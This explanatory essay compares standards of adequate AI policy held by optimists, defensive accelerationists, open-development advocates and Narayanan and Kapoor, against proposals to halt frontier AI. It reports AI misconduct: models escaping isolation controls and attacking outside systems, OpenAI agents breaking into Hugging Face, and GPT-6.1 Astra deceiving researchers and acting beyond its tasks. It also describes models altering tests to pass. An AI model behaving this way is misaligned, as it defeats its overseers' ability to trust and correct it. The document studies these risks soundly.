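# What adequate AI policy means to technology optimists, defensive accelerationists and advocates of open development

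## What makes an AI policy adequate, and the standard these camps reject

AI policy consists of the laws, treaties, company rules and public spending meant to bring the benefits of artificial intelligence and limit its harm. Nearly everyone who works on it wants some, but they disagree about how much is enough. Many people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI call a policy adequate only if it can slow or stop the building of more powerful systems. Other informed people reject that test and apply their own. They include technology optimists, defensive accelerationists (who want protective technology to come first), advocates of open development, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

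The AI systems these camps are arguing about are already very capable. The newest public models in December 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Models at several leading labs have also escaped the controls meant to isolate them and attacked outside computer systems, which is one reason Ralston (2026) pleads with developers in *Stop!*. The US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid switch to new cryptography, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*.

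Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Someone who asks Claude to check a rental contract is using one over the internet, so Anthropic can watch for abuse, change the model or cut off that person's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can download, run and modify it. A doctor's office can run one on its own computer, so that no patient records leave the building. But the developer can't take back a copy once anyone has downloaded it.

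### The risks in dispute

AI could do harm in several quite different ways, and people who talk about "AI risk" often have only one of them in mind.

- Misuse: someone sets out to do harm and AI helps, as when a fraudster has a model write a convincing email to a company's accountant.
- Accidents: nobody means any harm, and a system fails at its job. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis. It missed two thirds of the cases. One of the clues it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
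- Loss of control: AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot promptly stop.
- Concentration of power: a small group of firms or states gains lasting dominance because it controls AI.
- Slow social harm: job losses, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press build up without any single disaster.

How a camp ranks these dangers largely determines its policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favors a halt. In the institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that humanity could probably survive cyberattacks, engineered diseases, economic upheaval and police states. They do not expect it to survive losing control to a superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

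Narayanan and Kapoor rank the same dangers in almost the reverse order. They call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI working against its makers' intentions, with disastrous results) by far the most speculative risk on their list. By that they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation will show whether it is coming. They argue that if AI develops as earlier technologies did, the slow social harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

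The remedies conflict. Someone who fears loss of control above all will want few developers, because they are easier to watch, but someone who fears concentration of power will see that as the outcome to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own proposals have this problem, since encouraging open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could release an uncontrolled superintelligence if it isn't.

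Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include licenses for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open weights. Strong painkillers are restricted on the same principle, since only a licensed pharmacist may dispense them. Resilience is a society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm, wherever the harm starts. Stock markets gained some resilience after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Automated trading continued after the crash, but with new circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast.

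Whether resilience can be enough depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds weak spots in software can help a thief break into an online shop, but the shop's owner can also run it first and fix what it finds. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in cybersecurity the owner tends to have the advantage. Scher and colleagues worry that even if defenders win in the end, there will probably be a period when AI can carry out attacks and nobody has yet hardened all the important systems. They add that with some technologies, possibly biological weapons, defense may never catch up.

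### The four parts of a standard

A standard of adequacy is the condition a policy must meet to count as good enough, given what its holder expects AI to do. Spelled out in full, it has four parts:

1. A forecast of harm: what AI will do, how bad it will be and how soon.
2. A condition: the state of affairs that policy has to bring about.
3. A sign: the evidence that would show that the condition holds.
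4. A trigger: the event or measurement that would make the holder change course.

What people consider an adequate AI policy depends mostly on what they expect AI to do. Buterin (2026), the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, contrasts two forecasts in *Contra Scott on SURA*. If AI turns out to be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet, the natural instinct is that all of humanity should share it, and that a small group in one country should not get to decide who is a second-class citizen. If superintelligent AI may instead be less than three years from being able to destroy the world, the natural instinct is horror that anyone is still building it. Both reactions are understandable, and people can't resolve their disagreement over them without discussing the forecasts.

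It is easier to say that AI development may continue once it is safe than to specify how anyone would know. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers states that have capped the computing power for training AI and must decide when to raise the cap. A good test would track the real danger and leave no room for argument about whether it had been met, but tests that do one tend to do the other badly. A fixed date is trivial to check and has little to do with danger. A period without AI incidents is also fairly easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what would happen without the cap, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the danger most closely, though experts could argue for years over whether there has been enough of it. Finke also surveyed arms-control and environmental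 agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

A stock market's circuit breaker has a definite trigger, because trading stops when prices fall by a set amount. AI policy has few triggers this definite. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company has warned investors that it may imminently meet that definition. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, and say it will remain important to track how quickly people adopt new AI applications. They don't give a rate of adoption at which governments should act.

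### The halt-or-limit standard

All four camps reject the standard that a policy is adequate only if it can halt or limit the development of frontier AI until someone has shown that it is safe to continue. An early version is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and governments should impose the pause if the labs refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarifies that the letter did not ask for a pause on all AI research or on products already on the market. In October 2025 the institute launched the current version, the Statement on Superintelligence,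 which Hardin (2026) quotes in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement's signatories, more than 50,000 by the Center for AI Safety's count, want a ban on developing superintelligence that would last not for a set number of months but until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Some people inside the industry now call for a slowdown too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did so in September 2026, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reports.

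The reasoning starts from how developers make these systems. They train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and no one can tell from those numbers how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't keep today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which ought to be easier than controlling more capable ones. With most technologies that would be tolerable, because engineers can learn from a failure and build a better version. But a superintelligence that did not share human goals could leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so even a low probability of that failure would be reason enough for a limit. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes stringent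 precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also want the limit to come early, because nobody can predict how much training it takes for a dangerous ability to appear.

Meeting this standard would require extensive restrictions. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (3⁵ = 243), too few to be monitored. The limits might stay for decades. The conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of success in alignment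 research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agreement among experts that its methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the drawbacks include lost benefits, the end of the American lead in AI and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

This argument is hard to answer by disputing the odds, since it works about as well at 2% as at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimating the probability at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Extinction by AI has neither a record nor a model to calculate from, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is fair, but rejecting a 10% estimate as ungrounded doesn't justify an estimate of zero.

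Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection, which is that they expect experts to stay divided over AI risk because the two sides start from worldviews that evidence is unlikely to reconcile. If they are right, a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus may never end, regardless of the actual danger. Finke, who favors an agreement to limit AI, addresses this problem by proposing limits that would run for five years while a new organization drafted the conditions for relaxing them. If the states could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let them expire.

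### The four camps

- Technology optimists are investors, founders and writers who credit markets and invention with most of human progress, and what they fear most is delay.
- Defensive accelerationists take their program from Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, and fear technology that makes attack easier than defense, which they expect to end in disaster or in rule by a few.
- Advocates of open development are the researchers, start-ups and companies that publish model weights or build on them, and they fear that a handful of firms or one government will decide who may use AI.
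- Narayanan and Kapoor, with the scholars who share their view of AI as a normal technology, fear that people and organizations will use it to deepen inequality and weaken democracy, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make this worse.

The camps overlap and can't be ranked neatly by how worried they are. Buterin, for example, thinks that existential risk from AI is a big deal, but also that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful. Three years later, he expressed sympathy for open-weight labs in China and elsewhere.

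Much of these camps' disagreement with the halt-or-limit standard is over the burden of proof. Under that standard, development waits until someone shows that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it to people who don't share the beliefs behind it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts an even heavier burden on those who would slow AI development. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in a manifesto that Fortune (2023) quoted, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

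## 2023: the optimists' case that AI is beneficial and easy to control

People who are optimistic about AI tend to have an economic reason or a technical one. Some expect benefits so large that delay becomes the main danger. Others conclude from how developers train AI that people will be able to control it fairly easily. Someone can accept either reason without the other.

### Delay as the main danger

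Marc Andreessen, who created the first widely used web browser, made the economic case in two essays in 2023. Shin (2023) reported that in the first, "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June, Andreessen offered hope of a utopia of shared wealth and enormous productivity. Ten days later, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed why the free market should decide the future of AI and why AI won't destroy the world. In the second essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October, Andreessen claimed that slowing AI will cost lives.

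For example, suppose AI would find a treatment that saves a thousand people a month. If a law delays the discovery by a year, 12,000 people die who would have been saved, and nobody will ever know who they were. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a mostly online movement with a similar outlook. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they trust markets to deal with most of the problems that arise.

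On this view, an adequate policy mostly leaves developers alone. Nearly every restriction delays something useful, so it is hard to say what evidence would change the mind of someone who holds this standard.

When Andreessen's manifesto came out, Fortune objected that hardly anyone wants to slow down AI in science and medicine. That may be true, but a cap on training general-purpose models would also slow the medical research that relies on them. Fortune's more serious objection was that AI could end lives as well as save them. Buterin, who shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, replied that the direction of technology matters as well as the amount.

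Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it on the firm's podcast in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and the firm republished the episode in January 2026 under the label "Perennial".

### The argument that AI is easy to control

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, according to a critical reply by the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. They called this "a tail risk worth considering". Their figure excludes disasters that people cause by deliberately misusing AI.

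The optimists compare controlling an AI with raising a child. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and nobody can measure or adjust more than a tiny fraction of them. Parents have to rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. An AI developer can read and change every parameter of a model, reset it, and repeat an experiment as often as necessary. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) describes brains as black boxes and AI models as white boxes. The optimists conclude that if crude methods work fairly well on people, much more precise ones should work better on AI.

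Critics accept that developers have this access but doubt that it helps much. Soares (2023) replies in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having a model's parameters is very different from understanding them. Byrnes gives the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" where "banana" would have done as well. Explaining this satisfactorily might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an airplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could probably explain that quickly. Byrnes also thinks Belrose and Pope give parents too much credit, because children are born with drives that incline them to be sociable. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to write those drives down for an AI.

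Still, developers don't need to understand a parameter to change it. Their main tool is gradient descent, in which a program measures the model's error on some task, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Training repeats this until the error stops falling.

Belrose thinks gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because it acts on everything inside the model, including any hidden plans. If a model were secretly plotting murder, the plot would do nothing to improve its answers. Gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that performs well, so training would probably remove the plot and put that part of the network to better use.

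But training changes a model only through its score, and a model that means well can get the same score as one that behaves well only during training. Belrose then has to rely on a preference for simplicity alone to favor the honest model, and how strong that preference is remains an open question. In other cases the score favors the wrong behavior. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass a set of tests might learn to alter the tests so that a broken program passes. Its score then goes up, and training strengthens the habit.

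Byrnes points out that a person can harbor a secret desire for years without the brain's learning erasing it. He suspects that an AI that kept learning as it worked, as people do, would be much less predictable than a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training. Belrose answered that the argument covers any system whose developers can directly adjust its internals, and that developers could test how the system behaves as it learns. That answer seems reasonable for small changes, but covering everything a system might learn over months of work would take a lot of testing.

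Belrose and Pope also expect AI to learn human values early in its training. A language model is trained on text that comes almost entirely from people and is full of their moral judgments. Children, too, learn the basics of right and wrong long before they could carry out a complicated fraud. If a model cares about people before it is capable of deceiving them, it should not want to deceive them. But a model can know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does. GPT-4's answers to moral questions resembled those of ordinary people, which is good evidence that it had learned what people value but much weaker evidence that it cared.

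Finally, the optimists extend their argument to AI that is smarter than people. They expect each generation of models to be only modestly more capable than the one before, so developers can use well-tested models to help control the next. Belrose acknowledges that this depends on gradual progress. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become far more capable than the rest. In 2023 she considered that unlikely, partly because each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in computing power. A sudden jump in capability would therefore be a natural reason for technical optimists to change course.

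Even if all of this is right, Byrnes doesn't think it supports a 1% estimate. A method of controlling AI helps only if everyone uses it, and some people will build AI systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, whether to make money, to win a war or just to see what happens. Whether humanity survives that depends on the offense-defense balance, among other things. Belrose replied that well-meaning people have kept dangerous ones more or less in check for thousands of years, and that well-behaved AI systems should be able to do the same with rogue ones.

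### Why they fear central control more

Even an estimate of 1% could justify a pause, because one percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, and most governments would accept considerable inconvenience to avoid an expected loss of that size. So the technical optimists also need to show that a pause would do harm. Belrose argues that it would make catastrophe more likely.

Belrose opposes a pause partly because researchers learn to control AI by working on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and in Belrose's view their theories from that period were mostly useless or misleading. A pause would bring those conditions back. It would probably also leave out some countries, and the least careful researchers would move there.

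Another reason is that ending the pause could cause the sudden jump that Belrose fears most. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a ten-year pause in training, a dollar would buy 16 times as much by the end, after four doublings, and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers could then use all of this extra computing power at once.

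A pause that also covered chips would reduce this problem, but enforcing it worldwide would require a much more powerful authority. Belrose thinks such an authority would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Some people say her objections apply only to badly designed pauses. She answers that she doubts a good global pause is achievable, and that she would oppose it if it were.

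The fear of tyranny follows from the premise that AI is easy to control. A dictator today depends on soldiers and police, who may refuse an order, and on informers, who miss things. AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would remove both limits, because it would follow every order and could read every message in the country. Better methods of control make it more important who uses them. Technical optimists therefore consider a policy adequate if it keeps control of powerful AI from being concentrated in a few hands and doesn't give a gatekeeper wide discretion over who may build or use it.

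That standard doesn't rule out all regulation. Rules that let an agency refuse an application only on narrow, measurable safety grounds would give it much less power than rules that let it judge whether a use is appropriate. Even a pause could spread power more widely if it held back all the leading companies equally and others caught up, though the leaders it didn't cover would pull further ahead if it held back only half of them.

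### Deception and unauthorized actions

In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. Users could trick it into saying harmful things, but people can be tricked too, and that doesn't make them ill-intentioned. Other optimists noted that each new OpenAI model had been better aligned than the last, and they saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse.

Some later models behaved worse than the optimists' case would suggest. In July 2025, after xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites the instruction to Grok as an early sign that AI is very difficult to control. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, researchers have also found blackmail,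 deception and cheating in tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Those tests are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use.

The clearest evidence against the optimists' trend came in September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the new model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's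 researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the combination of deceit and overreach potentially dangerous.

GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people more than its predecessors did, even though OpenAI could read and change every parameter and had every reason to make it honest. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that gradient descent reliably removes deception, and it suggests that control is considerably harder than Belrose and Pope argued. It is weaker evidence that the 1% estimate is too low, because that figure concerns AI far more capable than anything OpenAI has tested. An optimist can fairly reply that the system worked, since OpenAI tested the model, found the problem and kept it off the market, which is the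 kind of feedback that Belrose thinks makes AI safe. Lying to researchers also doesn't show that a model has a long-term plan to harm anyone.

Transformer reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects problems to be especially likely as AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will then have many more ways to hide what it is doing. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If he is right about the transition, success in controlling today's models may be little evidence that people can control their successors, and a plan to have each generation control the next could fail when control matters most.

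Jackson gives OpenAI credit for its decision but thinks a private company should not make it. Technical optimists would find this awkward because a company that decides alone has a lot of power, but so would a government office that could veto any model.

### How much risk is worth taking for speed

The economic case does not depend on AI being easy to control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI could be catastrophic, has since worked out how much danger might be worth accepting to develop it sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day as things are.

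His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left if it is never built. If it is built, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and people would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

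The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33% (1 − 40/60), still far above the 10% risk that many experts estimate.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, though, and waiting might make it safer, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. People die during a delay, at a rate of about 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. If safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year and that risk starts at 50%, someone who waits a year has a 97.5% chance of living to see the launch and then a 55% chance of surviving it. Their overall chance is about 54%, compared with 50% if the launch happens immediately, so waiting is better. If the risk starts at 5% instead, a year's delay lowers the person's overall chance from 95% to about 93%.

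In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is a few years at most. The delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In his model, never launching is best only when the danger is extreme and research makes almost no progress.

All of this counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, and someone who gives weight to those lives could reasonably wait much longer to reduce the risk by even a little. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on that view. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue for counting only living people as the view to adopt all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as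 an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström also has the interests of living people in mind, since he is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's advice is also less hasty than it seems from the 97% figure. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until developers have AI with broadly human abilities, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But a government that took his advice would need some way to stop a deployment, and it would have none under the policy of an economic optimist who demands only that the state stay out of the way.

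## 2023 to 2025: defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shared much of its enthusiasm but did not expect progress to go well on its own. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern and deliberate funding. Buterin concluded that new technology often solves problems older technology caused, but only when people set out to build the solution, and that companies that simply maximize profit won't reliably do so.

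Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that harm them or concentrate power. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" refers to the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a government might fund faster ways to make vaccines before research that makes viruses more contagious. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, already had a similar idea called differential technology development. Buterin's version puts more weight on democracy and decentralized power.

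In the sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin explained why he wants all the parts together. If people spread powerful technology widely but neglect defense, everyone is open to attack until someone offers protection and takes permanent control. If they rely on a central authority for defense, that authority may cause the disaster itself. He notes that Covid may have come from government-funded research. If they want decentralized defense without growth, they give up large benefits and can't stop others from quietly moving ahead. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss a similar ideal called "sanctuary technology".

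### Why defense protects freedom

A community that can easily protect itself has less need for a strong ruler. Buterin's main historical example is Switzerland, where power is so widely shared that many residents don't know who the president is. He credits the country's survival partly to clever politics and partly to the mountains, which make it hard to invade. On the open steppes of Eurasia, people had to conquer or be conquered, and they lived under much harsher rulers.

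The same reasoning applies to modern laws. If the air in schools and offices carried few viruses, a government would have less reason to order a lockdown. If computers were hard to break into, the police would have less reason to read people's messages in search of hackers.

This evidence is only suggestive, because a few selected countries can't establish a general rule. It also matters who controls a defense, not just how strong it is. Castles are defensive too, and they helped medieval lords rule the peasants outside them. Buterin recognizes this and says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like a feudal lord's.

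Like Belrose, he thinks AI could make tyranny much easier. In 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he fears that a political elite of 500 could run a country the same way. In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that Russia already lets some protests go ahead, uses facial recognition to identify the participants, and arrests them days or weeks later.

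### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and informational.

Physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin considers sturdy infrastructure more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains rather than the explosions and initial radiation, so villages that produced their own food and electricity would lose fewer people. Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022, is an example of such infrastructure that already works.

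An air filter is the simplest example of biological defense. Someone with Covid breathes out virus, which builds up in a closed room. If a filter removes the average particle in a minute instead of an hour, everyone else inhales much less virus. Buterin imagines a plague so contagious that each infected person infects 18 others, and he thinks clean indoor air could plausibly cut that to nine or fewer. Nine is still far too many, so he also wants early detection, cheap tests and vaccines that people could make locally within days of identifying a virus.

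Cyber defense deals with attacks in which any reasonable person can tell who the attacker is, such as a theft from an online bank account. Buterin is especially enthusiastic about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove one fact without revealing anything else. A website could check that a visitor is a citizen of some country without learning the visitor's name. Thousands of people have used the app Zupass to prove that they held a ticket to Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. Buterin also expected AI to help defenders find software flaws before attackers did, and events in 2026 tested this prediction.

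Informational defense covers scams and false claims, where people often disagree about who is in the wrong. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts. With a simple vote, the larger political faction would always win. The system instead looks for notes that people of different politics find helpful. It estimates a generosity and a political leaning for each user, and a helpfulness and a political leaning for each note, and it picks the values that best reproduce all the votes. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

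predicted vote = user's generosity + note's helpfulness + (user's leaning × note's leaning)

Suppose a note has a leaning of −1, for strongly left-wing. The formula predicts a vote one point higher from a left-wing user at −1, because −1 × −1 = 1, and one point lower from a right-wing user at +1. It attributes the left's enthusiasm to this shared leaning, so that enthusiasm doesn't make the note count as helpful. When the novelist Stephen King wrote that Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day, a highly rated note pointed out that the figure was for a month. The system's main weakness has been slowness. During the war in Gaza, some false posts spread for a day before a correction appeared.

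### A risk of about one in ten

In 2023 Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at around 10%. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Buterin had lowered it to 8% or 9%, mainly because AI had improved less over the previous year than he had expected. Wiblin has a similar estimate and called it almost the most inconvenient one to have.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that delaying AI by ten years would remove the danger completely, and that AI would otherwise prevent every death during those years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would cost about 620 million lives. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million. The numbers are close enough that small changes in the assumptions would reverse the answer. If the risk were 0.1%, the expected loss would be only 8 million and a ten-year delay would look absurd.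 If it were 50%, the expected loss would be 4 billion and going ahead would look reckless. (Like Bostrom's calculations, this leaves out future generations.)

Buterin compares the problem to Covid, which was serious enough to worry people but mild enough that they disagreed about how to respond. If it had been no worse than flu, nobody would have cared, and if it had killed 45% of the people it infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything down.

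Someone with the same 10% estimate but more trust in governments might want an international body to control all advanced AI instead of supporting d/acc. Buterin rejects that because he also takes seriously the danger of a permanent dictatorship. He has some evidence that others share this fear. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the wait every time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow the creator of a cryptocurrency are likely to distrust central authority, so the polls are weak evidence about the general public.

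Buterin doesn't trust competition to keep power spread out either. Suppose one company's AI is twice as capable as another's. If both improve by 10% a month, the leader stays twice as capable. But if a more capable AI also improves faster, because it does more of the research, its relative lead grows every month. Ethereum's developers faced no superintelligent competitor, and they still needed years of deliberate effort to reduce the share of their network that ran on its most popular software from over 70% to under 45%.

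Buterin's standard of adequacy follows from both fears. A policy is good enough if defense keeps up with attack and no small group has to receive extraordinary power to make that happen. Andreessen's full-speed approach offers no assurance that defense will keep up, and enforcing a worldwide halt would probably require the kind of authority Buterin fears. The weakness of his standard is that he gives no way to measure whether defense is keeping up, so a society could wrongly believe that it was until the first serious attack.

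### Liability

Buterin's 2023 essay said little about how to slow dangerous work. Critics in AI safety replied that building defenses would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had received. In *d/acc: one year later* he explained what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time as short as five years.

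He was wary of rules that depend too much on current technology. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent one for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and that governments would exempt them from ordinary safety laws.

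The milder of his two measures is liability, which would let people sue when AI harms them. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent empties a customer's bank account. The shop is the user, the company that sells the shop access to the model is the deployer, and the lab that trained the model is the developer.

Buterin thinks liability creates the best incentives when it falls on users, because they decide how the AI is used. A shop that had to pay for its agent's mistakes would prefer one that checks with an employee before doing anything drastic. The shop would also have no need to ask the government to ban open models or to collect everyone's identity documents. A user might be too poor to pay for a major disaster, or impossible to identify. Buterin replies that a developer's average customer has money to lose and will demand safer products, but he accepts that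 this is only a partial answer. Deployers and developers can usually pay more and have a lot of influence over how safe a model is, so he thinks it reasonable to hold them liable too.

Open-weight models complicate liability, since a developer can't supervise a copy that someone else runs. Buterin suggests thinking of liability as a tax on control, so that only developers who keep control of their models would have to use some of that control for the public's benefit.

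He would also consider making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A water company with badly protected computers could then face a lawsuit if an AI used them to attack the power grid. This would give almost everyone a reason to improve security, without anyone having to decide who may build AI.

However, lawsuits come after the damage. A company worth $1 billion has the same amount to lose whether it causes $1 billion of harm or $1 trillion, and no court can compensate anyone for extinction. Liability also does little to restrain armies, as Buterin admits. It should work best for accidents that are serious but survivable.

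### The soft pause

If liability turned out not to be enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He calls this a soft pause. Governments could prepare for it by requiring companies to register their AI hardware and verify its location, but he prefers a method that works through the hardware itself:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip, designed to resist tampering, into industrial AI hardware. They leave ordinary laptops and phones alone.
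2. The chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures each week.
3. Three major international bodies provide the signatures, and at least one of them has no ties to any military.
4. The same signatures work for every device, so nobody can authorize one data center without authorizing all of them. The chip could also demand proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, where everyone can see them.
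5. To begin a pause, a signatory stops signing. The hardware shuts down within about a week and stays off until all three sign again.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could start a pause alone. That makes it hard for a government to block a pause by pressuring the other two, but it also means an unrelated political quarrel could shut down most of the world's AI.

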